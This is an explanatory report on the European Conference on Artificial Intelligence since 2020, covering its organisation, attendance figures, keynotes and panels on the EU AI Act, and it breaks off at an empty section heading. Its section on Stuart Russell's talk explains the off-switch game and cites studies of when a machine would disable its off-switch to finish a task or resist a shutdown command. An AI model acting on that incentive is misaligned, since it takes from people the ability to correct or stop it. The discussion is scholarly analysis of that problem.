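# The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence since 2020: Santiago de Compostela, Kraków and Bologna

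## What is ECAI, and how were the editions since 2020 held?

The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) is a research conference open to work from every branch of artificial intelligence. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of AI societies, runs it with a member society and a local host. ECAI began in 1974 and became annual in 2023. Six editions fall between 2020 and 2026. Four stood alone: an online meeting in 2020, originally planned for Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain, and meetings in Kraków (2023), Santiago (2024) and Bologna (2025). In 2022 and 2026 ECAI shared its programme with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a larger series that began in 1969.

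### Origins and organisation

The founding date of 1974 was set retrospectively. According to EurAI's *History of ECAI*, the first meeting called the "European Conference on AI" was held at Orsay, near Paris, in 1982. EurAI was founded on the same campus on 14 July of that year, as the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI). The next conference, which Stefano Cerri organised in Pisa in 1984, was called the Sixth European Conference on AI. That number includes four earlier conferences organised by the British society AISB in Brighton (1974), Edinburgh (1976), Hamburg (1978) and Amsterdam (1980). Every later edition has kept the count, though EurAI says it only "(somewhat) justifies" treating 1974 as the first year.

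From 1982 to 2022, the conference was held in even-numbered years. It became annual with the 2023 edition in Kraków, although the objectives on EurAI's *About* page still include sponsoring "a biennial conference". EurAI's members are associations, each of which must have at least 25 people actively working in AI. The members dropped EurAI's earlier name, ECCAI, at a general assembly in 2015.

A member society that wants to host an edition has to bid for it. EurAI's *Call for bids to host ECAI-2029* rules out bids from convention centres, tourism bureaus and professional conference organisers. The society must name an organising chair, describe the rooms and the cost of getting there, estimate the sponsorship it can raise and budget for several levels of attendance. EurAI's general assembly then picks the winner.

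A university usually handles the local organisation. In Santiago in 2024, the Spanish society, AEPIA, was the national partner, and CiTIUS, the University of Santiago's research centre on intelligent technologies, was the host. More than 100 people worked on the local organisation, according to the centre's closing press release, *ECAI 2024 advocates for "public contribution" in AI* (2024). The Polish society, PSSI, worked with the Jagiellonian University, AGH University and the Krakow Technology Park in 2023, and the Italian association AIxIA supported the Bologna meeting. The 29th ECAI took place in Bremen from 15 to 21 August 2026, jointly with the 35th IJCAI, according to EurAI's *ECAI Conferences* page. The organisers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026 accepted 858 of 6,342 full submissions across all tracks. Athens is due to host in 2027 and Helsinki in 2028.

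### What the programme contains

Reviewed papers make up most of an ECAI. ECAI 2025's *Call for Papers* lists fourteen subject areas, including machine learning, robotics, planning, game theory and "Fairness, Ethics, and Trust". Papers can be up to seven pages long, plus one page of references. The programme committee is made up of researchers who review submissions and recommend which to accept. Reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. Authors have 72 hours to respond to the reviews before the committee decides.

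Accepted papers get either a talk or a poster by lottery. Ulle Endriss and Francisco Melo, who chaired the programme committee of ECAI 2024, explained in their advice to authors that they wanted to give both groups of papers the same standing and keep their own unconscious preferences out of the choice. Talks lasted 15 minutes, while posters had a two-minute "spotlight" on stage followed by a session of about 90 minutes in which visitors could ask questions. Authors who preferred a poster could have one.

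Around the papers stand several kinds of invited talk and side event:

- Keynotes are invited talks to the whole conference. The 2020 organisers called them plenary talks and had five, Stuart Russell's among them; Bologna had four.
- Frontiers in AI is a series of shorter invited talks on current research. There were four in 2020, and the proceedings of 2024 and of 2025 each contain eight Frontiers papers.
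- Panels put researchers together with people from industry and government. Those on ECAI 2024's *Panels and Special Sessions* page dealt with the economy, regulation, the next fifty years of AI and the policies of AI conferences.
- Workshops and tutorials come before the main conference, usually over two days, along with a doctoral consortium in which PhD students present their work.

The Conference on Prestigious Applications of Intelligent Systems (PAIS) runs alongside ECAI, with its own call and reviewing, for papers on systems in practical use. In Kraków it lasted a single day and accepted 10 of 17 submissions. A year later it accepted 35 of 71, and in Bologna it received 82 submissions. AIhub's *Looking ahead to #ECAI2025* (2025) places the Bologna edition within the four days of the main conference.

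### The four editions compared

| Edition | Dates | Place | Format | Official theme | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th (2020) | 29 August – 8 September 2020 | Planned for Santiago de Compostela | Online | "Paving the way towards Human-Centric AI" | Over 5,000 online attendees; 362 of 1,363 full papers accepted |
| 26th (2023) | 30 September – 4 October 2023 | Kraków | In person | None on the conference website | Over 1,000 participants expected beforehand; 390 of 1,691 reviewed papers accepted |
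| 27th (2024) | 19–24 October 2024 | Santiago de Compostela | In person | "Celebrating the past. Inspiring the future" | Over 1,600 participants, a third from outside Europe; 544 of 2,344 papers accepted |
| 28th (2025) | 25–30 October 2025 | Bologna | In person | None on the conference website | 2,500 participants in a press report; 23% of 2,667 full papers accepted |

The paper counts in the last column come from the proceedings, so they are firmer than the column's other figures. For Kraków, Gal, Nowé and Nalepa (2023), in *ECAI 2023*, give 1,896 submissions, of which 1,691 went to review. The Santiago counts come from Endriss, Melo and colleagues (2024), in *27th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI 2024)*. For Bologna, Lynce, Murano and colleagues (2025), in *ECAI 2025*, report 3,266 abstracts, a record, and 2,667 full papers. The acceptance rate was 23% all three times,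 so ECAI grew because more people submitted, not because the committee became more lenient.

Attendance is harder to compare. The figure for Kraków is a forecast from Poland Convention's *ECAI 2023 Conference for the First Time in Poland* (2023), which also mentions submissions from 58 countries on six continents. Do it in Poland's *Krakow hosted ECAI 2023*, written after the event, reports participants from over fifty countries on six continents. The two country counts are close enough that the second may be the count for submissions, reused for participants.

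Carles Sierra, then president of EurAI, said in the CiTIUS release that the 2024 edition in Santiago had set a record, surpassing all previous editions. This can be true only of in-person attendance, because Santiago's online edition in 2020 drew three times as many people.

The figure of 2,500 participants for Bologna comes from the Italian newspaper *Il Mattino*, which printed it while the conference was still running. *Inês Lynce's role at record-breaking ECAI 2025 featured in Il Mattino* (2025) repeats it in a summary from INESC-ID, the Lisbon research institute headed by Lynce, who was one of the two programme chairs. Two other numbers in that summary need care. According to the summary, submissions have doubled since 2023, but the proceedings show full papers up by a little under 60%, from 1,691 to 2,667. The summary also puts the programme at over 700 papers. An acceptance rate of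 23% gives only about 613, so the newspaper must have added the PAIS papers, the system demonstrations and probably the invited and journal papers. These discrepancies don't make 2,500 participants implausible, but the figure is a newspaper's round number, not an organiser's final count.

Only two of the four editions had a motto. The ECAI 2020 website showed "Paving the way towards Human-Centric AI" under the conference's name, and ILLC's *24th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI 2020)* notice called it the "general theme". The 2024 motto marked the fiftieth anniversary of Brighton, if the count starts with AISB, as the organisers explained on ECAI 2024's *27th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page. The ECAI 2023 site presented only the city and the programme. The ECAI 2025 organisers declared no theme but came closer to one in the invitation on their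 site, where they wrote that AI would be "the key" to understanding sustainability as a whole and mentioned the computing centres around Bologna.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first and second of these editions. Within months, millions of people were using generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images or other content, which had been a research speciality. No ECAI took it as a theme, but organisers drew attention to it. Closing the Santiago meeting in 2024, Sierra described the papers on uses of language models such as ChatGPT as "particularly relevant". The Bologna call for papers uses the term more narrowly, as the heading of a rule that mainly concerns AI-written text in submissions.

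### The move online in 2020

The 24th ECAI was due to open in Santiago on 8 June 2020, and on 11 March the organisers still expected to keep that date. Two days later they moved it to 29 August, and on 8 June they cancelled the in-person meeting. ECAI 2020's *COVID Awareness* (2020) page includes all three statements, the last with a detailed plan. The organisers wanted "a truly digital congress" rather than a face-to-face one held over video.

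The plan was for 419 presentations, plus workshops and tutorials: 5 plenary talks, 374 oral papers, 36 posters and 4 Frontiers in AI talks. The oral papers were the 362 full papers of the main conference and 12 from PAIS. For each one, the authors recorded a 12-minute video, which attendees could watch well before the session, and then took questions live by video and chat. Each poster was reduced to a single slide, and its author also took live questions. The plenary and Frontiers speakers talked live for 45 minutes, then spent 15 minutes answering questions that a chairperson chose from the chat.

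The organisers also extended the main conference by a day, to run from 31 August to 3 September. Other online conferences had advised them against long days, and an extra day meant fewer parallel sessions. Each day had three technical sessions, a plenary talk and a social event. The hours were a compromise between time zones, and the organisers admitted that some people would have to make sacrifices. Workshops and tutorials took place before and after the main conference, and the whole event ran until 8 September. In the evenings there was a live walk along the Way of Saint James, Galician cooking and a concert on replicas of the instruments carved on the cathedral's Portico of Glory.

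Attendance was free for everyone except main-conference and PAIS authors, who paid a processing fee of €350, or €190 if a student presented. One fee could cover several papers by the same person. If nobody had paid for a paper by the end of June, it was dropped from the proceedings. Authors and sponsors thus covered the cost of free attendance. Magdalena (2020), the publicity chair, put the free sign-up in bold type in his announcement to researchers, *24th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI2020)*.

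More than 5,000 people attended, according to the organisers of the later Santiago edition. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1,600 of 2024, because it could include people who signed up for free and watched only a couple of videos, rather than travelling to Galicia for six days. Still, EurAI considered the result a success and gave Santiago the 2024 edition because of it.

### The case against hybrid meetings

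According to IJCAI-ECAI 2022's *IJCAI-ECAI-2022 Technical Program* (2022), the 25th ECAI met in Vienna from 23 to 29 July 2022 together with the 31st IJCAI, in person but with recorded talks for those who could not travel. IJCAI-ECAI 2022's *Program Overview* misnumbers it as the 23rd ECAI. By the time the conference returned to Santiago, the programme chairs, Endriss and Melo, had ruled out online presentations.

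The organisers had considered a hybrid meeting, with some speakers in the room and others on a screen, but rejected it. They argued that a conference exists so that researchers can meet and exchange ideas, which works best face to face. They also said that people who have travelled to a conference find it frustrating to watch a stream or a recording in a "possibly almost empty" room, and that hardly anyone pays attention to the remote speakers. Running both forms at once would also cost more, so registration fees would have to rise noticeably for everyone.

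These points apply to mixed meetings and mostly not to the fully online model of 2020. That conference had no physical room that could be half empty, and no speakers on site to compete with remote ones for the audience's attention. Cost even favours the 2020 model, since going fully online let the organisers abolish most fees, while adding a stream to a physical conference means paying for both the hall and the platform. Endriss and Melo offered no figures for any of their points, though anyone who has sat through a streamed talk in a lecture hall will probably recognise the second.

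They did not discuss researchers who cannot travel at all because they lack money, a visa or good health. The Vienna organisers had provided their recordings with such people in mind, and the 2020 organisers had promised free access to "anyone, anywhere in the world". Putting talks online afterwards lets these researchers watch without making the conference hybrid in the sense that Endriss and Melo rejected, but it does not let them present. The Bologna organisers again planned an in-person event, and would publish an accepted paper only if at least one of its authors registered with the intention of presenting it there.

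## What did invited speakers say about generative AI, trustworthy systems and AI risk?

The organisers announced seventeen keynotes for the four editions. Only Stuart Russell's, in 2020, was about people losing control of AI. Several later ones were about whether systems already in use can be trusted, and about half were on other subjects, such as voting rules or robot swarms. The table draws on ECAI's *Keynotes* (2020), its keynote page (2023) and its *Keynote Speakers* pages (2024, 2025).

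| Edition | Keynote speakers and subjects |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Stuart Russell (control of AI), Luc De Raedt (combining learning and reasoning), Carme Torras (assistive AI), Sylvie Thiébaux (consumer-owned energy systems), Moshe Vardi (generating correct designs from specifications) |
| 2023 | Gal Chechik (personalised image generation), Shannon Vallor (AI as a mirror), Emma Brunskill (responsible reinforcement learning), Ariel Procaccia (lotteries for citizens' assemblies) |
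| 2024 | Iryna Gurevych (fact-checking with language models), Marijn Heule (mathematics with symbolic AI), César Hidalgo (economic development), Iolanda Leite (robots that learn from people) |
| 2025 | Mohit Bansal (planning agents), Marco Dorigo (robot swarms), Edith Elkind (proportional voting), Marta Kwiatkowska (provable robustness) |

The shorter Frontiers talks were equally varied in subject. In the abstracts on ECAI's *Frontiers in AI* (2020) page, Magdalena Ortiz asked whether explicit knowledge and automated reasoning could make AI safer, and Randy Goebel wrote of "warning flags about trust and ethics" as AI moved into applications. AIhub's *What's on the programme at #ECAI2024?* (2024) lists talk titles including José Hernández-Orallo's on how to characterise general-purpose AI and Tomasz Trzciński's on "zero-waste" machine learning.

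### Russell's case for uncertain machines (2020)

Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was scheduled to give a talk titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" on the evening of 30 August 2020. *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances*, a page from CHAI, the research centre he directs, confirms that he gave it. In his abstract, on ECAI's *Stuart Russell* (2020) page, he expected AI eventually to exceed human abilities across a range of real-world decisions. He wrote that some mainstream researchers dismissed the danger, but that it was real and its technical side could be solved.

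Nine days later, Russell gave an online lecture in Vienna. Its abstract, on TU Wien's page *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence!* (2020), is identical to the one for his ECAI talk. His slides for the lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, are therefore a good guide to the ECAI talk, though he may have changed some in between.

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. People can't write down their objectives completely and correctly, and when the objective is wrong, a more capable machine produces a worse outcome. An algorithm told to maximise clicks on social media can learn what people want, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, even if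 it has no survival instinct. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it if it is "dead", so disabling its off-switch helps it complete the task.

Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what they are, and it treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Russell and his colleagues turn this into an "assistance game" between a person who knows the reward and a machine that must maximise it without knowing what it is.

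Suppose a machine has a plan that will be worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine acts alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first proposes the plan to a well-informed user who can veto it, the user will stop the plan in exactly the bad cases, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The veto prevents an expected loss of 4, so a machine that aims to benefit its user but is uncertain whether its plan will do so should not disable its off-switch.

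*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) proved the general result. If the user is rational, deferring is never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The gain shrinks towards zero as the machine becomes certain of the outcome.

The proof assumes that the person approves the plan exactly when it benefits her, which requires her to be both rational and informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the requirement that she be informed and lets the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. The machine can then have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational.

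Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that the person's answer may be misleading. People lie, deceive themselves or speak over a noisy line, and a capable machine will know this. In his example, an assistant believes an expensive hotel room is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40 and asking first has 40.5, so asking becomes the worse choice if the user's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

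The threshold depends heavily on how sure the machine is. In the ±10 example, if the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 6 − 10ε, so asking is better than acting alone as long as the error rate is below 40%. Neth's objection is therefore mainly a problem for confident machines.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded part of this point by noting that a self-driving car shouldn't offer a toddler a big red off-switch. They also modelled a user who makes mistakes, but mostly when little is at stake. Such mistakes do less harm than those in Neth's model, which are equally likely however much is at stake, so a machine can tolerate more of them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) later replied to the worry about irrational users in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They modelled a user with limited rationality and found that she has no incentive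 to lie to the machine in their game. They also found that the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

A necessary condition may not be sufficient, however, and a person with no incentive to lie may still be confused. These replies also don't help with a machine that is sure for bad reasons. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programmer's errors in the machine's model of human rewards can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

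Russell's slides list extensions of the basic theory to non-rational people and to groups of people. Russell (2022) pointed out in *If We Succeed* that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Work on assistance games has continued. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents them as an alternative to RLHF, the usual method of training assistants on human feedback, which can reward deception. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games in which the person's preferences change from round to round.

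### Vallor's mirror (2023)

In the last of his Vienna slides, Russell calls the problems of misuse and overuse "completely unsolved". By overuse he means that people could hand over so much to machines that they lose the ability to run their own civilisation. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, came closer to the problem of overuse in "The AI Mirror", a talk she gave in Kraków on 2 October 2023, according to the University of Edinburgh's record, *The AI Mirror* (2023).

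In her abstract, Vallor compared reliance on AI to climbing a dangerous, unfamiliar mountain while looking into a mirror that faces backwards. Companies market AI as a way to predict and navigate an uncertain future, but the systems learn from data that people have already produced, so they reflect how people have lived so far. Her description of a talk at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, *AI is a Mirror on Humanity*, adds that they carry our blind spots. She argued in Kraków that today's planetary crises require people to let go of unsustainable habits, and that a reflection of those habits can't show what should replace them. Working that out takes moral imagination and wisdom. She still saw a "vital role" for AI if people rebuild it for humane ends.

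There is little record of the talk itself. In a post collected by AIhub (2023), the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum described it as being about what we can learn about AI tools and ourselves from our mirrors and metaphors for AI, which fits the abstract.

The danger Russell described is a future machine that is more capable than people and pursues the wrong objective. Vallor's danger arises when people treat a summary of the past as a guide to what they should do next, which doesn't require a powerful machine. An off-switch wouldn't help much, since nobody would see a reason to press it. In *The AI Mirror*, a later talk for PhilTech Talks, she turned to harms to individual chatbot users, including loss of skills, delusions and suicides.

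Vallor's argument also raises a difficulty for Russell's remedy, because a machine that learns people's preferences from their behaviour will also learn the habits she thinks they must give up. Russell acknowledges a version of this problem when he asks whether the machine should help the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035.

Vallor's mirror metaphor is less convincing as a claim about what AI can do. Systems that learn from old texts have produced new mathematics. AIhub reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the aid of an AI model. But a proof doesn't settle Vallor's claim, which is about what societies should become.

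The other two Kraków keynotes that touched on generative AI were more technical. Chechik's abstract covers ways to teach an image generator a new personal concept that it can combine with those it already has. Brunskill's subject was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This method had recently improved ChatGPT. She wanted such algorithms to be fair, safe and robust when they make decisions about patients, students or defendants.

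### Gurevych on fact-checking with language models (2024)

Iryna Gurevych of TU Darmstadt presented measurements of the errors language models make. Her slides, *Towards Real-World Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2024), contain the detailed results.

Automated fact-checking usually has two steps: find evidence about a claim, then decide whether the evidence supports or refutes it. This works for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because trusted sources list Canberra as the capital, but it fails for "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19", because at first no study had tested the claim. The claim's apparent support was a real study from 2005, in which chloroquine acted against a different coronavirus in primate cells. To debunk the claim, a fact-checker has to explain that the study doesn't support it because it tested a different drug against a different virus, in cells rather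 than patients.

Gurevych worked with Max Glockner, Yufang Hou and Preslav Nakov on *Missci* (2024), a dataset for this kind of reasoning. They reconstructed 184 arguments, with 435 fallacious steps in total, from 150 fact-checking articles about misrepresented studies. A model receives the false claim, an accurate premise from the study and a detail that exposes the problem, such as the use of cell cultures. It must write the unstated false premise and name the fallacy.

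When the researchers supplied the false premise and asked only for the type of fallacy, accuracy reached 73.8%. When the models had to write the premise too, the best setup of OpenAI's GPT-4 got its first answer right 31.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for Meta's Llama 2 and 13.1% for random guessing. The automatic scoring counted an answer as wrong if the annotators hadn't thought of it, so the team also had people judge the answers. GPT-4's score then rose to about 50%, but Llama 2's best score fell to 10.7%, so the claim on Gurevych's slide that automatic evaluation underestimates performance is true only of GPT-4.

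The follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), reports a more worrying result. The researchers asked models about the false claims with and without passages from the misrepresented studies.

| GPT-4's verdict on false claims | From memory | With passages from the misused study |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| False | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Not enough information | 17.9% | 34.5% |

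Developers often give a model source documents to make its answers more reliable. Here the documents made GPT-4 more likely to label false claims as true, presumably because a passage that partly agrees with a claim looks like support unless the reader notices the missing step. The documents didn't have this effect on 100 true claims, of which GPT-4 labeled 60% as true from memory and 56% with the documents.

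In her extended abstract, Gurevych credits language models with a "strong ability" to reconstruct fallacious arguments, but on her slides she finds "clear limitations". The better model succeeded half the time, which is closer to the assessment on the slides. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old models, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

Gurevych devoted the other half of her talk to images. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, judged image-based claims with what she called "surprising accuracy", and its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. The open model LLaVA was overconfident. Her group also tried to recover the original context of misleading pictures, using 1,676 images from fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Their system searched the web for earlier uses of an image and then asked a model where, when and why someone took it. It did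 fairly well on location and motive but had trouble with dates and the image's source.

Leite's keynote at the same edition was closer to Russell's concerns. Her abstract is about robots that learn people's intentions without relying too heavily on human feedback. The need for such feedback is a practical limit on any machine that is supposed to keep asking for it.

### Kwiatkowska on provable robustness (2025)

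Marta Kwiatkowska, an Oxford computer scientist known for the verification tool PRISM, asks for proofs, whereas Gurevych tested models on examples. In her Bologna abstract, Kwiatkowska announced an overview of methods that give "provable guarantees of robustness" against manipulation. Her slides for an Amsterdam workshop five months earlier, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (2025), include an example of the kind of failure she has in mind, a network that classifies a red traffic light as green after a single pixel is changed.

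A classifier is robust at an input x, within a distance r, if every input within that distance gets the same label as x. For a linear classifier, the largest such distance can be calculated by hand. For example, suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. For x = (3, 1), the score is 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 8. Moving x by one unit can lower the score by at most the length of w, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the answer can't change until x has moved 8/5 = 1.6 units. The nearest point where the score is zero is (2.04, −0.28).

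The safe radius depends on how you measure distance. If r limits the change to each coordinate separately, as is common for pixels, the score can fall by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit of r, and the safe radius drops to 8/7, or about 1.14.

Large networks can't be checked with such a short calculation. Many consist of units that either pass on a weighted sum or output zero, and each combination of active and inactive units gives a different linear formula. Fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, and an exact check may have to work through a great many of them. Faster methods calculate an upper and a lower bound for each layer. If the label stays the same even in the worst case within the bounds, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the input may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose. A leading tool that combines bounds with case-by-case search can handle networks with millions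 of parameters, according to Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, but large language models have billions.

A successful proof applies to only one input and one kind of change, so a guarantee for small pixel changes doesn't cover fog or a rotated sign. It also doesn't establish that the label is right, because a network can robustly misclassify a red light as green. Participants in a Dagstuhl seminar on AI and formal methods described model checking, a standard verification technique, as proof of correctness with respect to a formal specification, which somebody has to write. Kwiatkowska has discussed the restriction to small changes, and her slides for FedCSIS (2023), a computer science conference, include work that goes beyond it, such as guarantees for the explanations of a network's decisions.

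Kwiatkowska and Russell both use the word "provable", but Russell's theorem is about whether an idealised machine will accept human control, while Kwiatkowska's methods prove far narrower properties of actual trained networks.

### Agents, verification and values

Bansal's Bologna keynote was about agents that use language models to plan and to work with other agents. In his abstract, trustworthiness means, among other things, that an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and that it accepts good arguments from other agents and resists bad ones. He also covered controllable generation of images and video, in which a model first plans a layout or a sequence of scenes.

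Three of the eight Frontiers talks on ECAI's *Frontiers in AI* (2025) page had verification at their centre and weren't limited to small changes in an input:

- Alessandro Abate trains neural networks to serve as certificates, meaning functions that establish a property such as safety. The network learns from samples, and a logical solver then checks it against the full model of the system.
- Eleonora Giunchiglia builds logical requirements into a network's structure, so that its outputs satisfy them by design. She still wants checks after training for requirements that are hard to express in a form the network can learn from.
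- Przemysław Biecek proposes a "Model Science" that studies trained models themselves, with verification as one of four pillars beside explanation, control and interfaces.

A fourth speaker, Franz Wotawa, argued that verification during development appears insufficient for self-driving cars, which also need monitoring on the road.

Workshops covered both values and verification. VALE, a workshop on values in AI, accompanied the conferences in Kraków and Santiago. Its calls for papers (VALE, 2023; VALE, 2024) set a limit of seven pages, and reviewers knew the authors' names, unlike at the main conference.

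ECAI (2023) hosted VeriLearn, a workshop on verifying learned systems, in Kraków, with twelve papers on the programme. Lorenzo Cascioli, Laurens Devos and Jesse Davis presented robustness checks for ensembles of decision trees, and Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues presented logical "shields" for safer reinforcement learning. The invited speaker, Giuseppe De Giacomo, started from the risk of letting an AI system decide its own behaviour. He proposed "framed autonomy", in which people set boundaries and the system may do anything within them. He expresses the boundaries as formulas in temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another, and an algorithm finds every strategy guaranteed to respect them.

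## What did the panels discuss about regulation, the economy and the future of AI?

ECAI's keynotes were mostly about research, but several of its panels discussed what governments and industry should do. The 2024 edition in Santiago had the fullest set of these panels, including one on European regulation less than three months after the EU's AI Act came into force. The 2020 and 2025 panels focused more on whether Europe could keep up with the United States and China. Most of the record consists of announcements, and the press releases that quote the Santiago panellists come from the conference's host.

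### How the AI Act treats a tool that ranks job applicants

The AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. For example, a company that is hiring may not use software to read applicants' emotions from their faces during video interviews. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. Software that ranks applicants is legal but high-risk. A chatbot that answers their questions only has to make clear that it is a machine, and the recruiter's spam filter is subject to no special rules.

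Most of the requirements apply to systems labelled high-risk. Before selling the ranking tool, its maker must look for ways it could harm people, check the training data for bias, document how the tool works, make it keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The employer must then tell applicants about the tool and assign someone competent to oversee it.

A program that only converts CVs into a common format can be exempt from these duties because it performs a narrow procedural task. Its maker still has to document why the exemption applies and register the program. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, keeps this requirement. The exemption doesn't cover the ranking tool because it profiles people.

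Kilian Gross, who headed the European Commission's unit for AI policy development and coordination, described the same structure in Santiago, according to CiTIUS's *Experts advocate for European AI regulation* (2024). He gave subliminal manipulation as an example of a banned practice. His examples of high-risk systems were those used for emotion recognition, critical infrastructure and evaluating job candidates. His description is broadly right but simpler than the Act. The Act bans subliminal techniques only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Emotion recognition is high-risk when a shop uses it on customers, but illegal when the shop uses it on staff.

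Another speaker was Clara Neppel, a senior director at the European office of IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. She said the rules would help companies know whether a system was acceptable on the market, because it would have to be analysed beforehand. Only high-risk systems need this analysis, and it rarely involves an outside inspector. The maker of the ranking tool, for example, would normally assess it itself. Under the Act, outside assessors check AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts, but the only stand-alone high-risk uses they check are biometric systems.

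CiTIUS also quotes Neppel as saying that Europe has "more vertical regulation" than other regions. In legal usage, a vertical law covers one sector, but the Act's legislators call its rules "horizontal" because they apply across sectors. Neppel may have meant something else by "vertical", or the translation may have reversed her point.

### Certainty, flexibility and the case against the Act

Beatriz Alvargonzález Largo, an economic adviser to the Commission, argued that the Act "is not aggressive for the market", since harmonised rules give companies stability and consumers security. She also wanted the rules to stay flexible, because markets and technology keep changing. Gross said the Act would build trust throughout the value chain and encourage research into trustworthy AI.

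Neppel valued Europe's attention to people and fundamental rights but warned that "we cannot legislate alone". She said that regulation in the United States concentrates on software because so many technology companies operate there. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, was more hopeful. Its *Timeline* entry on its approval of the Act in May 2024 describes the law as one that could set a global standard.

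All three speakers quoted by CiTIUS support the Act. The organisers had promised to examine the pros and cons of regulation, including its effects on innovation and competition, so there may have been more disagreement at the event than the press release shows. When ECML PKDD, another European AI conference, announced its own panel, it summarised critics' concerns that the Act may stifle smaller innovators, that its definitions may be too imprecise, and that regulation may never keep up with technology.

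The point about smaller companies is probably the most serious, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If assessing and documenting a ranking tool costs €100,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers spends €100 per customer, while a start-up with ten spends €10,000 per customer.

Supporters can reply that a start-up selling across the EU might otherwise face up to 27 national laws, which would also be a fixed cost. The European Parliament and Council have since conceded part of the criticism. In the Omnibus they admit that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made the burden "heavier than expected". They also rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because it was so unclear that it risked making too many systems high-risk. Small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified form of quality management that only the very smallest could use before.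 The legislators accepted that the Act had come before companies and authorities were ready for it, but they kept recruitment tools in the high-risk category and did not accept that the Act's demands on such tools were a mistake.

### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk rules for recruitment tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The table draws on the new law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

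| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty to promote staff's understanding of AI | Companies must support this understanding but no longer have to ensure it |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in force | More time for generative AI already on the market |
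| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output | New ban |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, including recruitment | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

Everything in the first four rows is therefore in force, the last part only since this week. Member states must also set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under official supervision. The European Commission gives the deadline as 2 August 2027, but the Council of the EU gives it as 2 December 2027.

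The delay has also drawn criticism from the opposite side. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was to "deregulate to accelerate". He said a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge, and that consumers would suffer. He was describing the Commission's proposal, and the final law is stricter in places. Companies may process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias only where strictly necessary, and must still register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

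His main point still holds after these changes. Laws on discrimination and data protection continue to apply during the delay, but they mostly help people after something has gone wrong, while the high-risk rules make companies look for bias in advance. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a ranking tool that is on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changes its design. Only tools meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The extra sixteen months therefore increase the number of tools that private employers can keep using under the old conditions.

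Alvargonzález Largo had asked for both certainty and flexibility, which the Omnibus shows are hard to combine. Legislators adjusted the rules when the standards were late, as she might have wished, but a company that had prepared for August 2026 could not be sure of the new date until a few weeks before.

### Work, growth and economic power

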